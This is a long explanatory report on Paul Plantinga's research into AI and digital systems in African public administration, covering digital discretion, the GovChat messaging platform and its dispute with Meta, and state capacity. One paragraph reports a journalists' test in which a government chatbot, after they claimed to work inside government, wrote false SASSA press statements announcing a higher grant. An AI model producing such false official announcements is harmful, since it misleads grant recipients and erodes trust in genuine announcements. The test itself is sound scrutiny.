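# Paul Plantinga's research on AI in African public administration

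## Who Paul Plantinga is and what the research covers

Paul Plantinga is a researcher at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's public research body for the social sciences. He studies how African governments adopt digital systems and, in work since 2019, artificial intelligence (AI). He asks who makes decisions about members of the public when a computer system does part of the work, whether officials understand the systems they answer for, and whether a state has the skills and standing to steer a digital economy. The studies draw on published literature, South African cases, and the policies and laws of twelve countries. None of them measures what happened to people after a public body began using AI.

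### Career

Plantinga earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg in 2000 and a master's in 2004, then a PhD in information technology from Monash University in 2012, according to his author profile at The Conversation. His doctorate was on the governance of information and communication technology, which broadly means how organisations decide who controls their computer systems and for what purpose. He also worked as a solution architect and engineer in mobile telephony and internet calling, according to his HSRC staff page, *Dr Paul Plantinga*.

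He moved into government in 2012 and spent the next four years at The Innovation Hub, which belongs to the government of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria. There he ran projects on open data (information a government publishes for anyone to reuse) and open innovation (looking for ideas beyond an organisation's own staff). At the HSRC he has managed the Policy Action Network project and led work on digital policy and on the use of evidence in policymaking. *Paul Plantinga*, a profile from the electronic government conference series ICEGOV, also lists an EU-funded project to widen digital participation in local planning and a part in establishing the African Observatory on Responsible Artificial Intelligence. "Responsible AI" usually means developing and using AI with fairness, accountability, transparency and benefit to society as priorities.

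The HSRC staff page gives his title as "Chief Research Specialist" in its heading and "Senior Research Manager" in its text. "Chief Research Specialist" is probably the newer title, because he was a Senior Research Manager in May 2024, when HSRC's *Doing online participation right* (2024) reported on a podcast he had recorded about public participation through digital platforms.

### The main studies

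The earliest of the four main studies is *AI technologies for responsive local government in South Africa*, a 2019 GISWatch country report published under the HSRC's name in a series on digital rights. The researchers asked whether AI-enabled government projects, and the policy and law around them, were likely to make local government more responsive and development more inclusive. Their main case was GovChat, an application for messaging local councillors.

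In *Digital discretion and public administration in Africa*, Plantinga (2022) synthesized existing literature to examine what governments about to adopt AI can learn from earlier digital systems in African administrations. He posted the paper as a preprint in January 2022, and the journal *Information Development* published it in 2024.

*Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2024) examines which existing policies and laws on data, automation and digital technology could help to govern AI. Plantinga wrote it with Kristophina Shilongo, Oarabile Mudongo, Angelique Umubyeyi, Michael Gastrow and Gabriella Razzano, using public documents from twelve countries. Canada's International Development Research Centre funded the study through a grant to Research ICT Africa for the African Observatory. The authors state that the funder had no part in the study's design or analysis.

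The most recent is a book chapter, *What capacities and legitimacy can the state use to support South Africa's digital economy?* (Plantinga, 2026). It looked at four areas of South African policy to find out what expertise and authority the public sector has to intervene more directly in digital markets. In *Africa's Digital Transformation and its Governance*, the book's editors, Karuri-Sebina and Ochara, present the chapter as a turn towards what public organisations and the individuals in them are able to do, which debates on industrial policy tend to overlook.

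Besides these four works, Plantinga co-wrote a 2022 UNESCO study of AI policy and use in southern Africa with nine others, including Shilongo as first author, and a 2024 paper with Nonkululeko Dlamini and Tanja Gordon on the roles public officials can play in online participation. He reviewed, but did not write, *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Maturity Assessment Framework for South Africa* (Craffert, Archer and colleagues, 2025), published with the German development agency GIZ.

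### The main terms, in one grant application

Suppose a clerk in a social grants office is reviewing an application. The applicant must have no income, but the bank statement in the file shows a single payment from a cousin. The clerk has to judge whether the payment counts as income, perhaps by asking whether the cousin pays every month or was helping with a funeral. Discretion is the room an official has to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. The clerk is a street-level bureaucrat, an official who deals with the public directly and decides individual cases.

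A clerk can use discretion to adapt a general rule to an applicant's unusual circumstances, but can also use it to favour a neighbour or turn someone away because of their accent. A government therefore has reason to reduce discretion to make decisions more consistent, while keeping enough for them to be sensible.

Now the office installs software. If the program checks the application, displays "probably not eligible" and leaves the clerk to decide, it is a decision-support system. If the program refuses the application and notifies the applicant with little or no human judgement, the office has moved to automated decision-making. The difference is less clear in a busy office, where a clerk with two hundred files to close and no means of checking the recommendations may accept every one, so that the program is effectively making the decisions.

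The law has the same difficulty. The African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection, which took effect in 2023, protects people from decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest "solely" on automated processing of data intended to evaluate them. GISWatch's country report reproduces the clause as a possible limit on what public bodies may automate. The clause is a sensible starting point, but "solely" doesn't specify how much thought the clerk must give a file before the decision counts as human.

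South Africa has run a grant much like the one in the example, the Social Relief of Distress grant. Its social security agency, SASSA, launched it during the pandemic and took applications only through digital channels. Polity's *Social grants and the future of digital payments in South Africa* (2026) describes how automated processes determined eligibility by comparing applicants' identity numbers with government databases, including those of the revenue service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. A clerk who refuses an applicant can at least hear the objection, but a contractor in another city may have chosen the matching rule that produces an automated refusal. Someone other than the clerk must then be accountable, with a duty to explain the decision and correct it if it is wrong. *Beyond Digital Displacement* (2025), a working paper from the Institute of Development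 Studies, investigates how digital technology has affected accountability in this grant system.

Plantinga's 2022 preprint belongs to a wider subject that researchers call digital discretion, which Johansson (2025) defines as how digital technologies affect street-level bureaucrats' freedom to decide. The preprint deals particularly with how responsibility shifts towards the people who design the systems.

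None of this requires machine learning. A grants system can run entirely on rules that people wrote by hand, such as "if this identity number is on the list of people receiving unemployment insurance, refuse". Anyone with access to the rule can read it, and an official who thinks it unfair can say which line should change. With machine learning, developers give a program the records of past applications and their outcomes, and the program adjusts a statistical model until its predictions fit those records reasonably well. The office can then use the model to score new applications, even though no one has written down the criterion. If clerks in one district used to refuse people too readily, the model may reproduce their habit, and an official reading the score would have no obvious way to notice.

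Plantinga and colleagues note that the definitions of AI used by UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cover both fixed-rule systems and machine learning, and they explain why regulators should still distinguish between the two. With fixed rules, a regulator mainly needs to know how people configured the system and whether it runs as they intended. With machine learning, the regulator must also examine the training data, the training method, later updates, and the accuracy and fairness of the results. Either kind of software can advise a clerk or replace one, so an outsider who knows only that an agency "uses AI" knows little about who makes the decisions.

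State capacity is the skills, resources and organisation that let a government design policy and carry it out. For the grants office, this would include staff who can write a sound software contract, databases accurate enough to match against, and an appeals desk that responds. Karuri-Sebina and Ochara draw on the political scientist Francis Fukuyama for a closely related idea, governance, which they define as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic.

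Legitimacy is the acceptance, by those affected, that a public body has the right to act as it does. The HSRC Press chapter *Freedom corrupted* likewise places it in the relationship between citizens and governments, and its abstract notes that clear benchmarks for it are hard to set. An agency can have capacity and still lack legitimacy. For example, a faster database would not by itself repair the damage described in the 2019 country report. People had used grant recipients' data without authority in order to exploit them, and this had damaged already limited trust in government IT systems.

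Plantinga uses the word a little more broadly. *Industrial policy and competition in the digital economy*, a short paper by Plantinga that preceded the 2026 chapter, listed experience, skills and enabling institutions as examples of capability, and law, knowledge, experience and control over resources or money as examples of where legitimacy may come from. These sources are grounds on which a public body can claim the right to act. An analyst would need surveys, interviews or some record of how people behave to find out whether those affected accept the claim, because reading statutes cannot settle that.

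### What each kind of study can establish

A literature synthesis looks for patterns in what other researchers have found. It can show that a problem has turned up in several countries under different systems, which no single case could show. Its reach depends on what those researchers chose to study. Johansson drew on 168 articles about digital discretion and describes a growing field, but a problem that appears in most articles may not appear in most offices. Plantinga's synthesis also draws implications for AI from lessons about earlier digital systems. This is reasonable where the trouble comes from an unreliable network or a badly drafted contract, since AI also depends on networks and contracts. It is less secure where the trouble comes from machine learning itself, because a model that changes with new data may fail in ways that a fixed rule never did.

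Case reports offer more detail about one place. A researcher can study one project's official plans, its legal setting and the problems its officials face, and can show that a risk is real enough to plan for, but not how common it is elsewhere. The 2019 report is further limited because GovChat's AI features were still only planned when the HSRC researchers wrote it. They could identify what might go wrong and which safeguards were missing, but they had no results to examine. Finding out whether AI had improved the service would require comparing, for example, response times and unresolved complaints before and after its introduction, ideally with similar municipalities that had not adopted it. The 2026 chapter covers four policy areas, though still within one country. It is better evidence of what expertise and authority the state might use than of whether the state will use them well.

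In a document review, researchers collect and compare policies and laws. This is the right method for finding out whether a country has, for instance, a legal provision on automated transactions, and anyone can check the answer against the text. But it reveals very little about practice. Plantinga and colleagues say they left out court decisions, departments' internal policies, the state of implementation, and evidence of informal influence by bodies outside government. A country with a well-drafted law and no one to enforce it would therefore look much the same in their review as one where inspectors apply the law every week. They chose ten of the twelve countries because research partners worked there, mostly in southern and eastern Africa, and added Benin and Egypt to cover some of the west and north. As they acknowledge, the sample favours two regions and the English language, and it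 should not be treated as representative of the continent.

Some of the documents are also probably out of date, because the review concentrated on material from 2018 to 2023 and South African policy has changed considerably since. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had to withdraw a draft national AI policy after someone used AI to write it, and that he promised a replacement by March 2027. In November 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa announced a separate AI Action Plan, to follow from a working visit to Silicon Valley, according to SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026). Older statutes on data protection or electronic transactions change more slowly than strategies, so the review's account of established law has probably aged better than its account of AI policy.

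## Literature synthesis: how digital systems change officials' decisions

Plantinga's digital discretion study examines what happens to officials' judgement when a government moves its rules into software. In the abstract, he says the most significant change is a shift of responsibility from street-level bureaucrats to system-level bureaucrats. A system-level bureaucrat is an official, consultant or contractor who shapes decisions by designing an IT system and its rules. The term includes people such as a database developer at a software company who has never met a grant applicant.

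Researchers who cite "Plantinga 2022" and "Plantinga 2024" are citing the preprint and the journal version of this one study.

### From the clerk to the designer

A law might give a grant to people with "insufficient means". A clerk with a paper form can ask a farmworker when the harvest ends. A program needs a numeric limit, so a developer sets one at 600 rand a month and then has to choose the period over which to measure income. The farmworker earns 3,000 rand in one month and nothing in the next five. If the program counts only the latest month, it rejects her at harvest time. If it averages over six months, her income is 500 rand a month and she qualifies. Parliament did not vote on the averaging period, and the developer may have chosen it because of how the bank's data files arrived.

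Here the developer is making policy while building a system. Plantinga writes that AI raises new questions about this merging of policymaking and development. One reason is that the policy choice becomes harder to find. In a fixed-rule system, someone can point to the line that sets the averaging period. With machine learning, the developer chooses which past records the model learns from and what it should predict. A model that predicts which applications clerks would have refused will rank people differently from one that predicts who will be short of food next month. Choosing between them is a decision about what the grant is for, though it can look like a technical setting. When developers retrain the model on newer records, the policy in practice may change again without anyone writing a new rule.

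Plantinga also expects AI to intensify two older concerns about officials, epistemic dependence and policy alienation. Epistemic dependence means relying on knowledge held by other people or systems that one cannot check oneself. This is common. A housing official who isn't an engineer, for example, trusts the engineer's report on a cracked wall, and can ask for a second opinion. Dependence becomes a problem when the only people who can explain a refusal work for the company that sold the software, or when the model is too complicated for even them to explain.

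Policy alienation is officials' sense of being cut off from the policy they have to carry out. A clerk who can't explain a refusal, and who had no say in the rule behind it, may stop thinking of the grant as something she helps to run. Alienation and epistemic dependence often go together, but they need different evidence. A researcher could establish epistemic dependence by finding out whether anyone in the ministry can read the code or inspect the model, but would have to ask officials about alienation because it is a feeling.

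In their twelve-country review, Plantinga and colleagues observe that many new AI policies seem to reinforce the idea of autonomous technology, and they warn that this can weaken local actors' sense of agency. Egypt's national strategy, for example, has a category called "AI decides, human implements", which includes projections of how many staff an organisation needs. A personnel manager who reads that could reasonably conclude that her judgement is not wanted. The warning is plausible, though the review contains no interviews with officials who had read such policies.

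### Why African administrations may be more exposed

Plantinga describes African public administrations as especially vulnerable when they adopt AI. Judging by the works he cites, outside money and expertise are probably a large part of the concern. These works include Goldsmith's article on foreign aid and statehood in Africa, and one by Brunette, Klaaren and Nqaba on procurement in South Africa's "contract state", which does much of its work through contractors. He also cites Heeks and colleagues on ride-hailing platforms and "institutional voids" (missing or weak institutions) in developing countries.

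Digital systems could make epistemic dependence worse. A ministry that builds a system with a donor's grant may have no budget to change it once the grant ends. If only the supplier understands the code, the ministry has to pay the supplier to find out why the program refused someone. The supplier may also have designed the product for a country with reliable electricity and complete population records.

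All of this can happen outside Africa too, and a small town in Europe can be just as dependent on one software company. A synthesis of research on one continent has no comparison group, so it can give reasons to think African administrations are more exposed but can't show that they are. Exposure must also vary a good deal within a country, since a well-staffed revenue authority can hire people to check a supplier's work and a rural municipality may not be able to.

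### Four considerations for adopting AI

Plantinga draws four broad considerations for AI from the literature on earlier digital systems. Each describes a kind of failure that is fairly easy to trace, though he names no particular African systems in the abstract.

Plantinga begins by saying that local organisational practices and the reliability of the underlying infrastructure both affect the integrity of the recommendations that decision-support systems give officials. As a hypothetical example, clerks might type 0 when they don't know an applicant's income because the grants form won't accept a blank. If developers train a model on these records and test it on a portion they held back, the model can do very well while treating unknown income as no income, because the test records contain the same zeros. Similarly, an office whose internet connection drops every afternoon may save up its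 paper forms and enter them all on Fridays, so the dates in the database reflect the connection more than the applicants. Somebody would have to compare a sample of records with people's real circumstances in the offices where the software will run, because a better algorithm would not fix either problem.

Plantinga's next consideration is inclusive decision-making, which he describes as a balance between the "(assumed) objectivity" of data-driven algorithms and the influence of different stakeholder groups. The qualifier "assumed" matters because accurate data can still misrepresent need. For example, a municipality might rank water repairs by the number of complaints it receives through an app. A settlement where forty households share one tap may send in hardly any complaints because few people there have data on their phones. Residents who could question the ranking would spot this quickly.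 But stakeholders can also include a councillor who wants his own street done first, and a fixed ranking is some protection against him. An administration that simply defers to either the algorithm or whoever turns up at the meeting will therefore treat some people unfairly. Here Plantinga does not say how much weight each should get.

The third is "exception and accountability" in how organisations fund, develop, implement and use digital and AI platforms. "Exception" could refer to a person whose case doesn't fit the rule, like the farmworker, or to a government setting aside its ordinary rules, for instance by buying a platform in an emergency or running it as a pilot for years. Plantinga probably has the second meaning at least partly in mind, since he attaches the word to funding and development, and the later twelve-country review cites an article by McQuillan called "Algorithmic states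 of exception". South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, as a pandemic measure, has this kind of history. Even when an emergency justifies moving fast, governments should decide who answers for mistakes before the contracts are signed and the staff move on.

The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* is closer to the first meaning. It uses cases of automated eligibility checks and sanctions to argue that algorithmic tools, because they rely on statistical regularities, can mishandle atypical cases and obscure who is responsible. The two meanings are connected in practice, because if a government skips the usual checks when it buys a system, people whose circumstances nobody thought to test are the most likely to suffer.

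Finally, governments join up data that used to sit in separate places because they want a complete understanding of people and events. Plantinga also asks how policymakers try to limit the risks. The relief grant's database checks, which Polity describes, show why governments find this attractive, since they can catch a person who has a salary and claims to have none. But errors accumulate as an agency checks more databases. Say an agency checks three databases and refuses anyone who appears in any of them. If each database wrongly flags 2% of eligible people, and the errors are independent, the agency will wrongly refuse almost 6% of them (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059). Adding a fourth database raises the figure to nearly 8%. The agency could reduce the damage by asking applicants about a match instead of refusing them because of it.

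Linked databases also miss some information that adding more databases won't supply. A bank record can show that a cousin sent money, but not that the money was for a funeral, which the clerk used to find out by asking. *Beyond Digital Displacement*, the working paper on accountability in South Africa's grants, describes the resulting tension between the constitutional right to social security and technology reforms aimed at efficiency.

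### Officials' roles in online participation

If responsibility is moving towards the people who design systems, a government needs to know which of its staff could help design them. In *Implementing e-Participation in Africa*, Plantinga, Dlamini and Gordon (2024) examine this question for e-participation, the use of digital tools to let people take part in government decisions. Many such projects have failed, especially in Africa. The usual explanations are that the technology came from a place with different values, or that open, fast-moving digital projects clash with bureaucratic habits. The researchers point out that little is known about what officials do, or could do, in these projects.

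They did a desktop analysis of existing projects, most of them African. They concluded that e-participation needs officials in a variety of roles, who bring different values to the work. They mention legal specialists who write guidelines for complying with data protection law, communications officials who learn to moderate conversations on social media, and technology developers who explore new ways to verify people's identity online.

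System-level bureaucrats can therefore include lawyers and communications officers. A lawyer who decides what personal data a platform may collect shapes the system just as a programmer does, and so does a communications officer who decides which comments stay up. Clashing values may even be useful, since a lawyer's caution about identity checks could stop a developer from collecting more data than the project needs. But researchers doing a desktop analysis can only find the roles that somebody wrote down. To show that these roles are necessary for success, as Plantinga and colleagues suggest, researchers would have to compare projects that had them with similar projects that didn't.

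In *How Do Researchers and Public Officials Co-Navigate e-Participation Implementation?*, Ayodele, Plantinga and colleagues (2025) used action research, in which researchers help to carry out a project while studying it. The project aimed to pilot e-participation in six South African municipalities (seven elsewhere in the article) between 2022 and 2025, with money from the European Union and South Africa's National Treasury. The researchers paid particular attention to bricolage, or improvising with whatever tools are at hand. Cheap cloud services made this easier because users could put together a working set of tools quickly, but they also raised new questions about privacy and how the tools would fit with other systems.

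Drawing on the early stages of the pilots, the researchers recommend strengthening front-line officials' ability to act on both the social and the technical side of a project. They also favour technology that users can adapt, and want officials in similar municipalities to learn from one another. These recommendations are sensible and based on first-hand experience, but the researchers were also running the project, so they had a stake in its success. The recommendations may also be harder to apply in other kinds of work, since an official who organises public meetings has more room to experiment than one who pays out grants.

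### Whether discretion really moves

In *The complexities of digitization and street-level discretion*, a qualitative case study of one public office as it digitised, Alshallaqi (2024) concludes that system-level and street-level discretion shape each other and that neither displaces the other. Alshallaqi disputes the idea that clerks lose whatever designers gain, which Plantinga's description of responsibility shifting "away from" street-level bureaucrats can suggest.

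The zeros in the income field show how this can happen. The designer made the field compulsory, so the clerk could no longer leave it blank. She entered a zero instead, which passes the check and may help the applicant. If the designer notices and bars zeros, clerks may start typing 1. Each changes what the other can do. The clerk keeps some discretion throughout, but she can no longer write a note in the margin to explain herself.

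Alshallaqi's (2019) doctoral thesis, *The endurance of the pre-bureaucratic and eGovernment hybridity at the street-level*, shows in more detail how old practices survive. Alshallaqi shadowed and interviewed people at a Department of Citizens' Affairs in Saudi Arabia, where the government had introduced electronic services partly to bypass officials' personal and informal ways of dealing with the public. Work became more efficient, but the department kept its paper-based process for ordering documents for security reasons, and staff continued to pass work unofficially to "Tracer" offices, which handle clients' dealings with the bureaucracy. The case comes from outside Africa, and local customs of using personal connections explain part of the result, but the thesis is still good evidence that installing a system doesn't by itself stop officials from using their own judgement or doing favours.

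Alshallaqi found that relations between supervisors and subordinates also affect how front-line staff use their discretion, and that new technology changes those relations. In *Revealing factors influencing digital transformation in South Africa's social security organisations*, Frota, Chitiga-Mabugu and Mazenda (2025) similarly describe disempowered staff and stifled innovation, and recommend that hierarchical leaders become people who enable collaboration. If that would work, some of the apparent effect of software comes from how managers use it, and an agency could restore some discretion without changing the software.

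Reviews of the wider literature give Plantinga more support. In *Digital Discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017. They say digital discretion is expected to reduce street-level bureaucrats' personal influence on policy, but note that researchers had paid less attention to whether it changes policy outcomes. Johansson (2025), in *Research on digital discretion*, covered 168 articles, most of which show what Johansson calls "subjectification" effects. Roughly, this means that people come to understand themselves and their work in the system's terms, as street-level bureaucrats become "screen-level" or "system-level" ones. So most researchers who have looked find that digital systems change front-line work profoundly, but this does not show that front-line discretion disappears.

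Johansson argues that this literature concentrates on how individual officials cope with new technology and neglects the politics of how governments initiate, formulate and decide on policy. Plantinga addresses this gap by asking how policy-making merges with system design. A synthesis has less to draw on here, because many studies examine how officials use digital systems but apparently far fewer examine how design decisions are made, such as the choice of an averaging period.

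Much of the African argument holds if "responsibility" is distinguished from "discretion". Designers make choices that clerks used to make, or that nobody made, and a government that can't say who made them has an accountability problem regardless of what clerks do. Alshallaqi's findings suggest this problem may be even worse, since a refusal can result from a designer's rule and a clerk's workaround together, with no record of either. The bolder claim, that front-line officials lose their discretion, is weak for decision-support systems, where a person still handles the file and can improvise, but much stronger for automated decision-making of the kind the relief grant used, where an applicant may never reach a clerk.

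The extension to AI is the least tested part. The preprint predates the wide use of general-purpose chatbots, which don't fit neatly into a division between clerks and designers. A clerk who pastes a difficult application into a chatbot has chosen to use it, so in one sense she has gained discretion. But she is relying on a model whose developers have probably never heard of the grant, and her ministry may not know she used it.

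## South African cases: GovChat and the capacity of the state

In 2019, before he turned to the wider literature, Plantinga helped to study GovChat, a South African system that was about to incorporate AI. GovChat was the main case in a country report on local government. The report carries only the HSRC's name, but Global Information Society Watch's *GISWatch 2019 Sneak Peek* (2019) credits it to Plantinga, Rachel Adams and Saahier Parker. GovChat later ran into serious trouble, so we can check some of their concerns against events.

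### GovChat and its planned AI

The Department of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs, the national ministry that oversees municipalities' basic services, launched GovChat in 2018 as a public–private partnership. People could send questions to councillors and officials through a website, WhatsApp or USSD, the text menus that work on even the cheapest phones. They could also rate police stations and schools, view service requests, and offer blankets or food for their ward councillor to collect.

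The department expected GovChat to make government "instantly accessible to over 16 million people", according to the GISWatch report. The plan was to add automated replies and "predictive trend mapping" in 2019, and to let people type questions in ordinary language from 2020. Officials had a practical reason to want this, since if forty residents report the same burst pipe, the municipality has to recognise the duplicates so that it sends only one repair team. The City of Tshwane, which includes Pretoria, already expected AI to acknowledge and combine repeat queries.

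Plantinga, Adams and Parker were judging the department's plans rather than AI in use. They thought its expectations were ambitious, but noted that MomConnect, a health ministry messaging service for mothers, had registered over two million subscribers.

### Four groups of concerns

The first problem was access. The researchers put internet penetration at 53.7% and said it was especially poor in rural areas, where people would gain most from reaching a councillor remotely. Prepaid mobile data was among the most expensive in Africa, and virtual assistants worked mostly in English. USSD avoids some of these problems, but a text menu can't do much with a long question in isiXhosa. The residents best placed to use the new features would therefore tend to be those who already had a smartphone and could afford data.

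The researchers raised concerns about privacy and trust. A government able to analyse public comments could answer complaints quickly, but it could also use the comments to influence an issue as it emerged. The researchers described facial recognition on Johannesburg's street cameras as perhaps the most controversial state use of AI at the time. There was also mistrust within local government, where some officials might resist a system that could expose mismanagement. Because an opaque AI system could make wrongdoing harder to see, the researchers wanted practitioners to work with elected officials and civil society to strengthen existing ways of holding municipalities to account.

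The third group concerned explanation and accountability. Municipal officials often had limited technical skills and already struggled to explain how platforms like GovChat processed data. This was an early instance of the dependence on system designers that Plantinga later described. South Africa's main data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), refers to "sufficient information about the underlying logic of the automated processing". The researchers doubted that providing this would be feasible or useful for AI systems, which are complex and adapt over time. They had the same doubt about the extensive "right to explanation" that Europeans debated while drafting their data protection law.

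Suppose a municipality ranks water repairs with a model that weighs 300 inputs. Giving a resident all 300 weights would not tell her why her street came last. It would help her more to learn that the system had recorded only two complaints from her street, and that she could ask someone to correct the record. The researchers' doubt is therefore a good reason to ask for a different kind of explanation rather than give up on explanations. They took roughly this view, and called for a definition of "a reasonable level of understanding and explanation" that would also cover simpler automated systems.

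Their last concern was small data. With few local records, a model can overfit, which means that it learns chance patterns in those records and then predicts new cases badly. In an invented example, a town has records of eight water pipes, and a developer checks 200 yes-or-no facts about each pipe to see which ones predict bursts. If the facts are as irrelevant as coin flips, each has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight outcomes (1/2⁸). The chance that at least one of the 200 matches perfectly is about 54% (1 − (255/256)²⁰⁰). The developer may then mistake an irrelevant fact, such as whether a pipe is near a church, for a predictor of bursts. With thirty pipes, the chance of such a false match falls to about one in five million.

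Small populations also make it easier to re-identify people in a database that has had names removed. In another invented example, a town has 2,000 adults, of whom half are women, one in fifty is 43 and one in twenty has a degree. If these facts are independent, the number of 43-year-old women with degrees is about 2,000 × 1/2 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1. In a city of two million adults, the same three facts would describe about a thousand people. A municipality could publish age bands instead of exact ages, but would lose some detail that planners might need.

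The researchers also asked who benefits from the data. Demand for AI training data pressures local offices to collect more of it for national and global projects, while the people who supplied the data lose control of it. The researchers suggested looking at data cooperatives, in which contributors decide together how others may use their data.

### What the researchers recommended

The researchers recommended better public understanding of science and technology, legislatures and regulators with enough expertise to oversee AI, and system developers who could assess the risks of re-identification and discrimination. They also wanted principles for "algorithmic accountability" that municipalities could adapt, and research on translation and interfaces. They argued that AI should enhance, rather than replace, the face-to-face dealings that people often trust.

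Their most practical proposal was the algorithmic impact assessment, a structured examination of whom a system could affect and how, usually done before an organisation starts using it. For GovChat, an assessment might have examined whether people on USSD would wait longer for an answer, who could reuse the data, and what would happen to it if the company failed. The researchers valued assessments mainly as a way to start a broad discussion. They did not say who should carry one out or whether a bad result should stop a project. This is a weakness because a department could hold the discussion and still launch the system on a date it had already announced.

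### What became of GovChat

The pandemic changed GovChat's purpose. In early 2020 the company set up a WhatsApp portal for the Social Relief of Distress grant. The portal processed more than 13 million applications in 2020 and 2021, according to *What's at stake in the GovChat vs Meta personal information 'data war'?*, a Daily Maverick article by the investigative non-profit Open Secrets. GovChat offered the service for free to SASSA, the social security agency, and so avoided a competitive tender.

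The portal depended on WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook (now Meta). The Competition Commission, which investigates breaches of competition law, alleges that Facebook decided in about July 2020 to remove GovChat from WhatsApp (Moyo, 2022, *Facebook vows to defend WhatsApp 'abuse' by GovChat*). Meta argued that GovChat had broken the terms of use. GovChat had signed up to monitor public services, but during the pandemic the government used it for awareness messages, symptom tracking and test results (Business Day, 2023).

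GovChat alleged that Facebook wanted government business for itself (McLeod, 2021, *Facebook is trying to muscle us out of the market, GovChat alleges*). The Competition Tribunal barred Facebook for six months from removing GovChat (Engineering News, *Competition Tribunal grants GovChat interim relief against WhatsApp, Facebook*). ITWeb reported that the Tribunal found removal would cause GovChat irreparable harm and damage the public interest at a critical time in the pandemic, but could not conceive of "any real prejudice" to Facebook.

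In March 2022 the Commission referred Meta to the Tribunal for prosecution. It had found that WhatsApp's access terms were "designed to shield and insulate Facebook from potential competition", according to Stuff's *Facebook charged with anticompetitive behaviour* (2022). Meta replied that its rules protected citizens' information and that GovChat was putting its commercial interests ahead of the public, as Malinga (2022) reported in *Victory over Facebook came at massive cost, says GovChat*.

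GovChat was still on WhatsApp, but it was running out of money. In December 2022 it entered business rescue, a procedure in which an outside practitioner tries to save a company in financial distress. Business Day attributes this to legal costs and to contracts that took longer than expected to secure. GovChat's investor, Capital Appreciation, set aside R70.8 million against the possible loss. In *GovChat dream turned into 'nightmare', says founder*, Mzekandaba (2023) quotes the founder, Eldrid Jordaan, as saying that Facebook and WhatsApp had "a huge role to play". Both accounts may be right, since a young company still waiting for contracts would struggle to fight a long case against Meta.

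Capital Appreciation (2024) told shareholders in March 2024 that it had limited its funding of GovChat. It later said that GovChat would have no further operating costs, and that the only spending would be on the litigation, by Capital Appreciation and other shareholders. By December 2025 GovChat was describing itself to the Tribunal as a "dormant shell" that had lost some of its data, according to Daily Maverick's *Competition Tribunal tests limits of GovChat evidence in Meta dominance case*. The Tribunal had not yet held the main hearing on whether Meta broke the law.

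### Whether the concerns proved relevant

GovChat's reach is hard to compare with the promised 16 million. Jordaan claimed over 8.8 million active users in Malinga's article and, a year later, an "impact" on well over 13 million people in Mzekandaba's. Many of them probably came to apply for a grant. The figures show that a government messaging service could attract a very large audience, but they provide little evidence of whether councillors became more responsive, which was GovChat's original purpose.

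The concerns about access and privacy are fairly well supported. Daily Maverick reports that grant recipients and activists at a workshop on digital grants called for cheaper data, better internet access and more South African languages. Recipients also asked what might happen to the information they had to hand over. They had reason to ask, because an earlier contractor's control of grant payments had allowed linked companies to deduct money from recipients' accounts for products they did not know they had bought. Bradley Sacks of Capital Appreciation had spoken of big data and payments as an opportunity for GovChat. Open Secrets feared that the company would make money from applicants' data, but presented no evidence that it had done so.

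Sacks also described GovChat as built on AI, among other technologies, but that doesn't establish whether the automated replies or trend maps ever reached users. The concerns about explaining AI therefore remain largely untested in this case. The dispute with Meta was about access to WhatsApp and the use of data, and small data played no part in it.

The researchers missed a risk that turned out to be important. They listed WhatsApp as one of GovChat's channels but didn't discuss what would happen if WhatsApp's owner withdrew access. They recommended considering competition law, but as a way to protect personal information. Even a full understanding of GovChat's code would not have enabled an official to keep it on WhatsApp.

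Newer systems give better evidence about AI itself. In October 2026 the South African news site GroundUp tested RSA Facts, a government chatbot meant to counter misinformation. Cedras (2026) reports in *Government's new anti-misinformation chatbot generates misinformation* that the chatbot wrote a false SASSA press statement after journalists said they worked inside government. The statement included SASSA's real toll-free number and announced that the relief grant would rise to R1,500 a month, when the real amount was R370. The journalists were trying to find faults in a pilot and did not report that anyone had been misled. But they obtained similar statements several times, and a false announcement from an official chatbot could easily damage trust in real announcements.

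In August 2026, the public service department launched another chatbot, with Meta and a company called Juicetel. It answers questions about public service policy in nine languages, and the minister, Mzamo Buthelezi, said it "does not make decisions", according to ITWeb's *DPSA intros multilingual AI chatbot* (2026). SAnews' *AI chatbot brings Batho Principles to the future* (2026) says it is meant to reduce the time officials spend searching for information. Supporting more languages addresses one of the 2019 concerns. The minister's assurance is less comforting, because an official who relies on the chatbot's wrong summary of a circular may still make a wrong decision.

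### What the state can draw on

GovChat's troubles had a lot to do with contracts, money and regulators, which are closer to the subject of Plantinga's 2026 chapter on whether the state has the capacity and legitimacy to intervene in digital markets. In it, Plantinga examines four "policy sub-systems", which are roughly the organisations, people and rules that deal with a particular policy area:

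- data and algorithms
- demand-side instruments for technology start-ups, meaning measures that help them find customers
- coordination of digital governance
- African integration

He concludes that "less visible" as well as traditional actors could contribute significant expertise and resources. This is more hopeful than the usual complaint that the state lacks skills, since it suggests that some of those skills exist in places policymakers overlook.

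In an earlier draft, which covers the first three areas but not African integration, Plantinga suggests looking to innovation agencies, industry associations and other "meso-level" organisations, which sit between national departments and individual firms. He also sees a role for supply-chain officials, who buy goods and services for government, and for competition institutions, which could advise on procurement or gather information about markets. Even a procurement clerk could matter to AI policy, because she may be the last official able to insist that a supplier hand over its documentation.

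According to the draft, the state controls the national identity and biometric databases, which are a considerable resource, but private companies' sometimes uncontrolled commercial use of this personal data has undermined the state's legitimacy as a custodian. The draft therefore recommends building policy skills in the ethical governance of data and algorithms, setting up institutions in which several groups can see how the state collects and processes data, and training officials in data protection, data sharing and contracting. It also suggests building on publicly and internationally funded research databases through African partnerships.

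In the draft, Plantinga is blunter about government as a customer, saying that departments tend to have low legitimacy and capacity for pre-commercial procurement, which means paying firms to develop products that are not yet on the market. He suggests training supply-chain officials in technology, perhaps starting with state-owned companies that adopt new systems early, and giving intermediary organisations more power to buy and fund. He also describes coordination between departments as weak, and partnerships with business as absent or "opaque and abused". Allocating money to shared goals instead of individual departments might help, if the National Treasury agreed.

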